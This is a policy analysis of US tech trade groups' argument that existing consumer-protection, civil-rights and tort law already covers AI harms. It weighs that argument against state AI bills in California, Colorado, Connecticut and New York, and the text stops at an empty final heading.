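# The tech trade groups' argument that existing law already covers AI harms

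## The trade groups, the state bills and the laws already in force

Between 2023 and 2025, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), four American technology trade groups, opposed state bills on artificial intelligence, arguing in part that existing laws already cover the harms. They said that a company that deceives customers, discriminates against job applicants or injures someone is liable whether or not it used AI, so a new AI statute is unnecessary or should only fill proven gaps. The strength of this existing-law argument depends on what the older laws prohibit and what the bills in California, Colorado, Connecticut and New York would have added to them.

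### The four groups

Companies fund all four groups, which lobby on their behalf. In comments to Colorado's attorney general, NetChoice (2026) described itself as a national association of internet and technology businesses. It said that under the state's new AI law its members would be both developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them on customers, applicants or workers. CCIA, founded in 1972, represents computer, communications and internet firms. TechNet is a network of technology executives whose companies range from start-ups to the largest in the industry. Chamber of Progress, which the former Google policy executive Adam Kovacevich founded in 2020, calls itself centre-left and says that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions.

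The groups' memberships overlap considerably. Amazon and Google backed all four during these fights, so four letters against one bill are weaker evidence of broad opposition than they look. A letter also doesn't commit every member. NetChoice, for example, ends its comments with a notice that they may not represent all its members' views.

A state bill goes through committees before each chamber votes on it, and a trade group can intervene at every step. Its lobbyists testify at hearings. It joins other organisations in signing coalition letters, which committee staff usually record in the analysis that legislators receive before a vote. Around the time of final passage, it can send the governor a letter requesting a veto. In all four states, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Overrides are rare, and California's last one was more than four decades ago, so the prospect of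 a veto can be enough to stop a bill. The law firm BCLP, in *Connecticut's Online Safety Act*, attributes the failure of that state's earlier AI bills to a veto threat from Governor Ned Lamont.

Trade groups also write to governors in support of bills. In August 2025, CCIA (2025) wrote to Governor Jared Polis of Colorado in favour of delaying the state's AI act. The groups keep lobbying after a law passes. NetChoice, for example, sent comments to an attorney general who was about to write the detailed rules.

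### The laws the groups rely on

Consumer-protection law bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban, and state attorneys general enforce the state versions. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A firm that advertises its tenant-screening software as free of racial bias without ever having tested it risks a deception case under statutes that do not mention AI.

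Civil-rights law prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other protected traits in fields such as employment, housing and credit. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when an employer sets its résumé filter to reject women. Disparate impact requires no intent, and could arise if the filter rejected everyone with a two-year gap in employment and so screened out far more women than men. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, a rejected applicant would first have to identify the practice and prove the disparity. The employer could then defend the filter as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if that defence succeeded, the applicant could win by showing that the employer had refused a less discriminatory alternative. Only some civil-rights statutes allow disparate-impact claims.

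Tort law lets an injured person sue for damages. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and a user takes it and falls ill, the court would ask whether the company owed that user reasonable care, whether a careful company would have tested for such answers or blocked them, whether the answer caused the illness, and what harm followed. Product liability, another part of tort law, can make a seller pay for injuries from a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness.

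Some older statutes also require disclosure. NetChoice's comments cite the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitle people to notice when a lender turns them down. Both apply whatever technology the lender used.

In April 2023 the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division gave this view official support in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. They declared that their existing powers apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. They also warned that the opacity of many systems makes it hard to know whether they are fair. The statement set out how the agencies then read the statutes they enforce, but it created no new law and did not bind the courts.

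Apart from the disclosure rules, these laws mostly impose consequences after a false statement, a discriminatory decision or an injury. The state bills would mostly have added duties that apply before any of these happens.

### What the bills would have required

The largest set of bills concerns automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, house or insure. Frontier bills deal with the most capable general-purpose models and the risk of catastrophic harm. California's AB 1064 was about chatbots and children, and Connecticut's SB 5 has provisions on all three subjects.

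| Bill | Main requirements | Fate as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated decisions** | | |
| California AB 331 (2023) | Impact assessments, notice, ban on algorithmic discrimination | Died in an Assembly committee, May 2023 |
| California AB 2930 (2024) | Similar; late amendments confined it to employment | Shelved without a final Senate vote, August 2024 |
| California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Last version: developer instructions; disclosure and appeal after an adverse outcome | Missed the Senate's deadline, August 2026 |
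| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, impact assessments, notice, appeal | Signed May 2024; repealed and replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Documentation, notice, data correction, human review | Signed 14 May 2026; duties start 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notice | Passed the Senate, stalled in the House |
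| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | As amended: notice, reasons, data correction, appeal | Passed the Senate, stalled in the House |
| New York S 1169 (2025–26) | Reasonable care, audits, reports to the state, notice, appeal | Not known to have become law |
| **Frontier models** | | |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits, liability to state lawsuits | Vetoed September 2024 |
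| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Signed September 2025; in force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As amended: published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; duties start 1 January 2027 |
| **Chatbots** | | |
| California AB 1064 (2025) | No companion chatbots for children if harmful behaviour is foreseeable | Vetoed October 2025 |
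| **Mixed** | | |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Notice of hiring tools, safeguards on AI companions, whistleblower protection at frontier developers | Signed May 2026; duties start in stages from October 2026 |

Nearly all the automated-decision bills use two terms from the table. An impact assessment is a documented test of a system for bias and other risks, before or during its use. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful different treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful effect on it, that results from using such a system. Later versions of the bills gave both ideas a smaller role.

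California shows this most clearly. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced all three of the state's bills. A labour union, the Service Employees International Union California, and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored the third, AB 1018. The Assembly passed it by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). That September Bauer-Kahan delayed the bill for a year to allow more time for talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and, as LAist reported, more than 70 opponents. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), a bill tracker, lists the bill's successive versions. An early text would have required developers to evaluate their systems' performance, and deployers to submit to third-party audits and let people opt out. Amendments removed the opt-out and the audits, turned the evaluations into impact assessments, and finally removed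 those too.

The business group OCBC called the August amendments to AB 1018 meaningful improvements in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), but it still opposed the bill, partly because businesses already operate under privacy, employment and consumer-protection requirements. The bill then missed the end-of-session deadline in the Senate and died, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which also opposed it.

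Newsom signed a narrower measure, SB 947, in the same session. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated decision system, and requires a human to corroborate the output when they rely primarily on it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no such ban in any other state; Newsom had vetoed a different version a year earlier. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts the signing among the year's wins for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

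Colorado was the only one of the four states to enact a broad automated-decision statute between 2023 and 2025, but the statute, SB 24-205, never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026. The legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. CFO Dive reported that Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block enforcement, alleging that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, and that the replacement bill, SB 26-189, dropped every reference to it. The new bill went from introduction to the governor's signature in two weeks.

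The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new act. A developer must give deployers technical documentation, including a system's known limitations, and a deployer must tell people when they interact with a covered system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which the attorney general enforces. The new act gives individuals no new right to sue, but it sets rules for dividing fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law.

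Colorado ended up with a statute that relies heavily on older ones. This is partly what the trade groups wanted, but the existing-law argument was not the only reason for it. State officials, including Polis, had worried since 2024 about the effect on innovation and competition, and by the end a lawsuit was pending.

Connecticut's SB 2 followed a similar path but did not reach the governor. The 2024 bill passed the Senate 24–12 and stalled in the House, according to the state business association's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (CBIA, 2025). The 2025 version originally included annual impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The Senate then cut the reasonable-care provisions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), but kept duties to notify people, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct the data and appeal. The House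 did not pass that version either.

New York's S 1169 would depart furthest from existing law. Under the amended text from the State Senate, failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination would itself be an unlawful discriminatory practice. Outside auditors would examine systems regularly, and companies would file the results with a state agency. The attorney general could obtain an injunction without proving that anyone was injured, which a negligence claimant always has to prove. If a company asked the court to dismiss the case, the court would presume that the AI system broke the law and caused the harm unless the company rebutted this with clear and convincing evidence, and an audit alone would not be enough. New York's two-year legislative term ends with 2026, so the sponsors of any bill still pending will have to start again in January.

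The frontier bills deal with harm on a much larger scale. Connecticut's SB 5 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against disasters on that scale and allowed the attorney general to sue. After Newsom's veto, the state enacted SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it and that safety and liability provisions were lost as a result. New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it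 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and the ban was dropped.

California did tighten its rules on chatbots. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 but in the same month signed SB 243, a milder law on companion chatbots. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which strengthens SB 243 by requiring operators to document a risk assessment for child users and submit to independent child-safety audits. Tobey and colleagues describe both requirements as unique in the United States. AB 1018 had also included assessment and audit duties, but they were removed before the bill was defeated.

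Connecticut finally passed an AI law in 2026. The House approved SB 5 by 131 votes to 17 and the Senate by 32 to 4, CT Mirror reported. Lamont signed it in late May (law firms give either the 27th or the 29th) and announced the signing on 2 June. The provisions on frontier AI protect employees who report catastrophic risks but do not require developers to publish a safety plan. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation. Operators of AI companions must respond to signs of suicidal intent and take measures to stop the product from manipulating minors. Employers must notify applicants and workers before an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision about them. As in Colorado, breaches of the rules on companions and hiring tools count as unfair or deceptive trade practices, and only the attorney general can enforce them.

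Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight point out that SB 5 requires no risk assessments and does not address "algorithmic discrimination". But the official text of SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), amends the state's job-discrimination statute so that an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of an automated tool. Although SB 5 does not require employers to test their hiring software, a good test could help their defence, because the state's human-rights commission or a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently, and what it did about the results.

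## The trade groups' case against new AI statutes

The trade groups argue that most of the harms behind the AI bills are already unlawful, because older laws rarely mention the tool a company used. They say a new statute would give companies a second set of duties aimed at the same harms, which would cost money to follow and cause confusion wherever its definitions differed from the old ones. They therefore want legislators to enforce existing laws and write new ones only for proven gaps.

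The argument is more persuasive when one compares software with the people it replaces. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter from a coalition of business groups that CCIA posted online, says automated decisions can be easier to trace than human discretion. The groups argued that if the rules for software are too onerous, companies will go back to human judgement, which has a poor record on bias. CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2026), a letter to a New York Senate committee, adds that detailed rules go out of date. If legislators had prescribed how two-factor authentication must work, CCIA wrote, they might have blocked passkeys, a newer way of logging in.

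The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from "this harm is unlawful" to "this duty is redundant". That inference holds only where the new duty does what the existing ban already does. For example, a rule that employers must tell applicants when software has scored them is not a ban on discrimination, so it is not redundant just because discrimination is already illegal. The groups dealt with this difficulty in different ways and asked legislators for different alternatives.

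### Existing law is enough

NetChoice (2026) made the fullest case that Connecticut needed no new rules, in testimony against SB 5 on 3 March 2026. Its director of policy, Patrick Hedger, said it was false that AI operates "in a legal vacuum". He went through the statutes one by one, relying throughout on an advisory the state's attorney general had issued six days earlier.

He started with the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer-protection law. His argument is strong where the harm is deception. A business already breaks the act by using AI to misstate a product's price or quality, by generating fake reviews, or by exaggerating what an AI product can do. The attorney general can demand documents, compel testimony, and seek restitution and up to $5,000 per violation, and consumers who lose money can sue. The FTC's powers overlap with the state's, and the agency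 had already sued several businesses over deceptive uses of AI.

The case is weaker on hiring. SB 5 as introduced would have required employers to disclose automated tools, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal. NetChoice argued that these provisions largely duplicate anti-discrimination law, citing Connecticut's own statutes, Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and others. These laws all prohibit discrimination, but NetChoice did not identify anything in them that requires an employer to tell rejected applicants that it used software in the decision, or why the software gave them a low score.

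The Connecticut Data Privacy Act is a closer match, with duties that resemble several in the AI bills. It gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, and to opt out of automated profiling that has legal or other significant effects on them. Companies must also assess any profiling that could cause an unlawful disparate impact. NetChoice had a fair point that businesses are left unsure which rules to follow when two sets overlap but differ. But the privacy act protects people as consumers, and Harriet Jones wrote in the *Hartford Business Journal* after SB 5 passed that the new law in effect extends similar protections to employees. The privacy act therefore does not duplicate SB 5's rules on hiring, the one kind of automated decision that SB 5 regulates in detail.

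NetChoice listed duplication of existing law last among its three main objections to SB 5, after First Amendment and due process concerns and the growing patchwork of state laws. It asked the committee to pass the bill's training programmes on their own and to wait for a federal framework before regulating. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), a committee summary of the testimony, CCIA also called the bill's non-discrimination provisions duplicative and unnecessary, and the state's business association argued that existing state law already protects employees. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on other grounds, objecting to its broad definitions, the pressure on companies to verify users' ages, and watermarking rules that it considered premature.

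### Stronger civil-rights law, for people and software alike

In Colorado, Chamber of Progress conceded that the older laws needed work. It told a state Senate committee in April 2024 that the sponsor of SB 24-205 was right to worry about discrimination in health, employment and housing, but that rules for AI alone would ignore discrimination by people (Chamber of Progress, 2024). In a veto request to Governor Polis on 10 May 2024, it said the state should instead strengthen the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, the Colorado Fair Housing Act and the Equal Pay for Equal Work Act (Chamber of Progress, 2024).

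The Chamber of Progress letter argued that victims should have the same remedy whether bias came from the data used to train a model or from the person who approved its recommendation, because it is not always possible to tell which was the cause. This is a good reason not to make liability depend on whether a machine was at fault, but a weaker reason to reject impact assessments, since testing a system is one way to find the source of bias. The letter also proposed no amendment to any of the three statutes, so it offered Polis a suggestion rather than an alternative bill. He signed the bill that month.

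Chamber of Progress had shifted its position by the time it wrote *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), its comments to the task force reviewing the new act. (The comments are dated 17 December 2025, but a copy existed in January 2025, so the year is probably a slip for 2024.) The group now said that Colorado's civil-rights protections already apply to algorithms, and that the legislature should close any "algorithmic loopholes" sector by sector. It warned that extra scrutiny of online conduct alone would give companies an incentive to discriminate offline. At a minimum, it wanted the act delayed.

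In Connecticut in 2025, Chamber of Progress returned to the idea of stronger civil-rights law and added an estimate of what the alternative, SB 2, would cost. Brianna January, its director for the north-eastern states, told the General Law Committee that compliance would cost approximately $224 million. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) notes that January set out the steps behind the estimate, but gives only the total. Without the number of businesses covered, the cost for each and the period, the figure shows little more than that Chamber of Progress expected compliance to be expensive. It is also a gross cost, with nothing subtracted for discrimination prevented or for testing that companies would do anyway.

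Matthew Wallace, who runs VRSim, a small Connecticut software company, saw the cost differently. He told the same committee that he already budgeted for AI testing during development. He supported SB 2 partly because it limited the required tests to bias, which kept the additional cost down. One company's experience cannot refute a statewide estimate, but it shows that the cost depends heavily on how much testing a company already does.

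### Find the gaps first

CCIA's January 2026 letter to New York is more cautious than NetChoice's testimony. CCIA wrote that existing laws address "many" of the risks of AI, and listed consumer-protection, civil-rights, privacy and product-liability law. It said legislators should check what those laws cover before proposing anything, and then confine themselves to "clearly defined gaps where demonstrable harms are not yet addressed".

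This version of the argument is the easiest to defend, because it holds even if existing law turns out to have a gap. It also requires a bill's sponsor to show both that a harm is real and that no current law covers it. CCIA objected that the outside audits and opt-outs in New York's S 1169 would be expensive, especially for start-ups, and that the bill could overlap with federal and sector-specific rules. But it did not itself compare the bill's provisions with the New York statutes that might already cover them.

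CCIA had earlier endorsed a measure to fill a gap in existing law. Connecticut's 2024 SB 2 included an amendment that would extend the state's law on intimate images shared without consent to images generated by AI. In *S.B. 2* (2024), CCIA praised the amendment as a model for other states. The gap was easy to identify, and a change to one statute could close it.

In the same letter, CCIA asked that liability fall only on those who "intentionally deceive, harm, or commit otherwise illegal acts", and did not yet argue that existing law already covers AI harms. Read literally, the proposed limit would be narrower than the laws the groups later relied on, since neither negligence nor disparate impact requires intent.

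TechNet made an argument similar to CCIA's later one at the hearing on Connecticut's 2025 bill. Its lobbyist, Chris Gilrein, wanted to "leverage existing laws and frameworks" and avoid the confusion of adding another layer (Miller 2025, *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes*). He was also concerned that the bill would burden a young industry and force the disclosure of proprietary information. He did not say which existing laws he meant.

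Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that co-signed several of the groups' letters, explained the underlying theory more plainly at that hearing. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, he wanted innovators to have as much freedom as possible to launch products and to face liability afterwards if they broke established consumer-protection and discrimination law, and he said the state could fill any gaps. This approach deliberately imposes no duties before launch so that companies can try things without permission, and it accepts that people will discover some harms only after they happen.

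### How the argument changes with the bill

The existing-law argument is strongest against bills on automated decisions, because discrimination statutes already cover the harm. Near the top of their April 2025 letter on AB 1018, the California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers wrote that discrimination by algorithm is already illegal because California's laws are "rights-based and not technology-specific". They had offered to sponsor a law confirming this.

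But the trade groups also asked the legislature to narrow the bill. They accepted that companies should take care to reduce bias and pointed out that many already conduct impact assessments. They wanted companies to do their own assessments instead of hiring outside auditors, who they said were scarce. They also wanted the law to exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer, let only the attorney general enforce it, and give companies at least 60 days to fix a violation before paying a penalty. They asked for the opt-out, notice and appeal provisions to be deleted.

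Many of the trade groups' best points had little to do with whether existing law was adequate. Staffing agencies, for example, search databases and the internet for people who have not applied for a job. If an agency had to give notice before using an automated tool, it would have to notify everyone the search might cover, including people who aren't looking for work. The coalition also objected to penalties of up to $25,000 per violation even where nobody was harmed, when California's privacy law sets a maximum of $7,500 for an intentional violation.

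The coalition said that current law already covers algorithmic discrimination, but it also said that AB 1018 would change what counts as discrimination in California. Both claims can be true only if the bill reached conduct that current law does not. The coalition acknowledged that the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which governs how businesses treat customers, usually requires proof of intent. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the law should cover more conduct, which can't be settled by pointing to what it already covers.

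When trade groups oppose bills on frontier models, their existing-law argument narrows to a claim about people who misuse a model. In an August 2024 letter, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and six other organisations urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse (NetChoice, 2024). The signatories called the harms it addressed, such as mass-casualty weapons, entirely theoretical. To address misuse, they favoured legislation that holds bad actors responsible, and they pointed to other bills the legislature had advanced. This is closer to an argument for different new laws than for relying on existing ones.

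CCIA and TechNet signed a separate request in September, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It mentions existing law only in an aside, saying that the signatories supported punishing bad actors, "which existing law already does". Their main complaint was that SB 1047 would make a developer responsible for what others did with its model, which they compared to requiring an engine designer to guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car with the engine.

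This is a reasonable argument to have about who should be responsible, but it does not show that existing law covers the harm. If someone uses a model to build a weapon, criminal law can punish that person after the attack. SB 1047 was meant to make the attack less likely by requiring developers to take precautions, and neither letter cited a current statute that requires them.

R Street's letter against New York's RAISE Act, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice also signed, mentions existing law in one clause. The signatories recommended enforcing current laws against harmful misuse, alongside industry best practices and support for safety research. Most of the letter concerns audits, liability for third parties and the effect on start-ups.

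A month later, Hedger (2025) left out even that clause in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. Writing for NetChoice, Hedger gave Governor Hochul five grounds for a veto: the patchwork of state laws, misplaced liability, vague standards, damage to innovation, and compelled speech. Hedger wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company liable when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter in its word processor. The comparison presupposes that the law can reach the driver and the fraudster, but Hedger did not argue that it could reach someone who misuses a frontier model, or that doing so would be enough.

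The main industry letter on California's chatbot bill does not argue that existing law already covers AI harms. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), a veto request that TechNet also signed, objects that the definition of a companion chatbot would cover almost any chatbot, that the bill would restrict teenagers' First Amendment rights, and that private lawsuits would stretch its terms further.

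The signatories also predicted a loss of tax revenue and showed how they calculated it. They took forecasts that AI will raise economic output by 1% to 15%, applied those percentages to California's roughly $266 billion in annual tax revenue, and arrived at a worst case of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year. This assumes that a bill about children's access to companion chatbots could cost the state nearly all of AI's economic benefit. In their more modest scenario, companies move 2,000 jobs out of California and the state loses about $29 million a year in income tax, but they assumed those moves without showing that the bill would cause them.

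NetChoice treated the chatbot provisions of Connecticut's SB 5 in much the same way. It objected to them on First Amendment grounds, while its detailed claims that the bill duplicated existing law concerned consumer protection, employment and data privacy. Tort and consumer-protection law may well apply to a chatbot that harms a child, but the groups did not rely on those laws in these letters. Doing so would have meant arguing that their members could already be sued over such harms.

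### Which officials adopted the argument

The clearest official support came from Daniel O'Keefe, Connecticut's commissioner of economic and community development and Governor Lamont's chief innovation officer. In February 2025, O'Keefe testified that the state's anti-discrimination statutes were already sufficient, Miller reported. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, he also thought the state should strengthen existing regulations instead of creating new ones. He warned that companies would leave Connecticut rather than comply with new rules.

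The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities took the opposite view at the same hearing. Its executive director, Tanya Hughes, strongly supported SB 2's safeguards against algorithmic discrimination because systems trained on data shaped by past discrimination can repeat it even if no one intends that. The commission is the state's civil-rights agency, so its judgement on whether discrimination law is sufficient deserves more weight than the economic development department's. O'Keefe also testified on SB 5 in 2026, but the Connecticut General Assembly's summary records no objection from him based on existing law. He supported the training programmes and a proposed AI policy office.

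Lamont went further than O'Keefe by putting the argument into a bill. His SB 1249 of 2025 would have generally barred defendants from using an AI system's role in an act as a defence to a legal claim, whether the system committed the act or helped to commit it. The rule would have applied to claims involving tort, contract, unfair trade practices, discrimination, and practising a profession without a licence, according to a bill analysis reproduced by LegiPlex (2025). The bill would have left the underlying duties unchanged. Lamont told legislators that it would close "any potential loopholes".

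Lamont also resisted SB 2 because he was concerned that it could drive technology start-ups out of the state, Craven (2025) reported in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. In July 2025, he still could not get his "arms around" Connecticut being one of the first states to regulate AI, according to the Hartford Business Journal's *At HBJ forum, Lamont, legislative leaders debate CT's struggling health insurance market* (2025). The following year he signed SB 5, which kept a narrower no-defence rule alongside the notice duties that NetChoice had called redundant.

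The other three governors gave different reasons on the main bills. In his message on SB 1047, Newsom faulted the bill for singling out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was, and he accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Hochul made closer alignment with California a condition for signing the RAISE Act. Polis did compare SB 24-205 with older discrimination law when he signed it, but he complained that the new act went further by regulating the results of AI systems regardless of intent.

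## The case for new statutes

Most groups that wanted new AI statutes agreed with the trade groups that existing law applies to AI. Consumer Reports (2025), a nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumers, told Connecticut legislators that civil-rights and consumer-protection laws "no doubt apply to AI products", but that cases under those laws are hard to bring when software makes the decision. NetChoice's list of statutes that ban discrimination does not address that difficulty, because a ban is of little use to people who can't find out that a company has broken it.

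Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), made the same case about SB 2, Connecticut's bill on automated decisions. EPIC did so in *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), and CDT in *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024). All three organisations wanted amendments. CDT also asked the legislature to slow down, warning that a hasty bill could conflict with laws that already protect workers and consumers.

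### Finding out what happened

A job applicant rejected by a program, unlike one who meets a hiring manager, may never learn that the program exists. CDT argued that without notice, people cannot exercise the rights they already have. EPIC went further and said that even people who know about the software have no right to learn how it works or what personal information it used. That claim is too broad, given the rights people have under Connecticut's privacy act and federal credit law.

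The trade groups rely on existing disclosure laws. In Colorado, NetChoice argued that federal credit laws already govern much of the disclosure that the state's new act requires. In its request for a veto of Connecticut's SB 5, NetChoice (2026) added that companies must already disclose in their privacy notices that they use consumers' personal data in AI models. Both points are correct but limited. A privacy notice describes a company's general practices and does not tell a particular applicant that software gave her a low score.

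The California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers raised a more practical objection to California's AB 1018. They described a factory where cameras spot a worker without a helmet and automatically stop the machinery. The employer can't sensibly warn the worker and offer an opt-out first. This is a good reason for a safety exception, but it hardly justifies dropping notice to job applicants. The New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), the text of S 1169, already waives advance notice for some urgent decisions, but only those that confer a benefit, such as housing or emergency funds.

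Notice rules can also fail because companies decide they are exempt. EPIC cited a study of New York City's law on hiring software, in which researchers checked 391 employers and found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audit reports or notices. The researchers partly blamed the law's definition, which left employers to judge whether their software "substantially" assisted or replaced human discretion. Some of the 391 may not have used such software, so the figure is not a count of violations, but outsiders could not tell which employers were exempt and which were breaking the law.

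CDT saw the same problem in Connecticut's 2024 bill, which covered only systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. A company that decided its system was not controlling would not have to disclose the system, and nobody would know to challenge that judgement.

Knowing that software was involved in a decision does not tell people how the decision was made. Consumer Reports described a résumé-screening program that had identified being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two best predictors of job performance, which no rejected applicant could have guessed. It also cited a hospital algorithm that was meant to identify the patients who would become sickest but actually predicted who would spend the most on care. Independent researchers found that the algorithm was biased against Black patients.

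Opacity also makes disparate treatment harder to prove because, as Consumer Reports pointed out, software can partly replace the people whose intent a court would examine. To prove disparate impact, a claimant needs data on how the software treated different groups, and the company usually holds that data.

CDT wanted companies to say beforehand which characteristics a system measures and how, and to explain the main factors in a decision within 14 days of making it. A company that couldn't give an accurate explanation would have to stop using the system for such decisions. This last demand is heavy because it could rule out an accurate system just for being complex.

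Chamber of Progress objected that notices and impact assessments could reveal sensitive business information, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of the 2025 hearing. Disclosure does carry that risk, but legislators can limit it. Under New York's S 1169, for instance, the attorney general would write rules for redacting sensitive parts of the reports that companies file. The California coalition's claim that software is easier to trace than human judgement supports the case for disclosure, because a company that can trace a decision should be able to explain it.

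### Testing before anyone is hurt

A successful lawsuit may bring compensation, but only after the applicant has lost the job or the flat. The impact assessments in the original 2025 version of SB 2 were meant to find bias earlier. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, Tanya Hughes of the state's human rights commission supported the bill and argued that only careful and consistent oversight could counteract unintended bias.

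The trade groups replied that many companies already test their systems. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Connecticut told the committee that the assessments would not protect people effectively, because companies would have to complete them but would not have to fix any discrimination they found. A year earlier, CDT had asked for a rule barring companies from using a system until they had dealt with the risk. It also wanted independent assessors, because some vendors had published misleading assessments based on data they appeared to have cherry-picked.

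An assessment could be useful even if the company had no duty to fix anything, because it would leave a record for an attorney general to examine later. That record could also tempt the company to test less thoroughly, so a testing law needs some control over the quality of the tests. When the California coalition asked for self-assessments, that control was the part it most wanted to remove.

The two sides also disagreed about letting people opt out. The California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers asked why anyone would send people back to biased human judgement once a company had tested its software. They added that if some groups opted out more often than others, systems that keep learning would have less representative data. CDT was concerned about disabled applicants who can't get a suitable accommodation in an automated test. Software that is fair on average may still misjudge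 them.

Public unease gives the opt-out some support. Consumer Reports surveyed 2,022 American adults in May 2024, and most were uncomfortable with each use of AI it asked about. According to EPIC, 72% were uncomfortable with AI having a role in job interviews. These results suggest that many people would want the choice, though they don't show whether existing law has a gap.

### Who has to prove what

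The sponsors of New York's S 1169 wanted to move the burden of proof away from the injured person. The bill's findings declare that developers and deployers should have to prove that their AI products do not harm New Yorkers.

The operative text does much less, as the New York State Senate's version shows. The presumption against the company applies only when it asks to dismiss a proceeding brought by the attorney general under the bill's enforcement section. If the company failed to rebut the presumption, the case would continue, but the attorney general would not automatically win. If it succeeded, the court would decide the motion under the ordinary rules.

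Courts generally already take the facts in a complaint as true when considering a motion to dismiss, so the presumption would help mainly where the attorney general suspects a system caused the harm but cannot yet explain how. A rejected applicant who sued on her own would not get this help, although she would probably know less about the software than the state's lawyers.

The enforcement section also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It lists the provisions the attorney general can enforce, including one that only defines whom the law covers, but omits the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. The attorney general might avoid this problem by using another clause, which makes companies liable for discrimination by their systems. Penalties would be up to $25,000 per violation for a developer and $10,000 for a deployer.

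The California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers raised a related objection to AB 1018. Under the April 2025 text, a company's compliance with the bill would have been relevant, though not conclusive, in a case under the Unruh Civil Rights Act. The coalition complained that a missed or faulty assessment could then count as evidence of discrimination under a statute that usually requires intent. They had a point, since a faulty assessment is weak evidence of intent to discriminate. But the clause would also have let a careful company cite its assessment in its defence.

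### Could a new law weaken the old ones?

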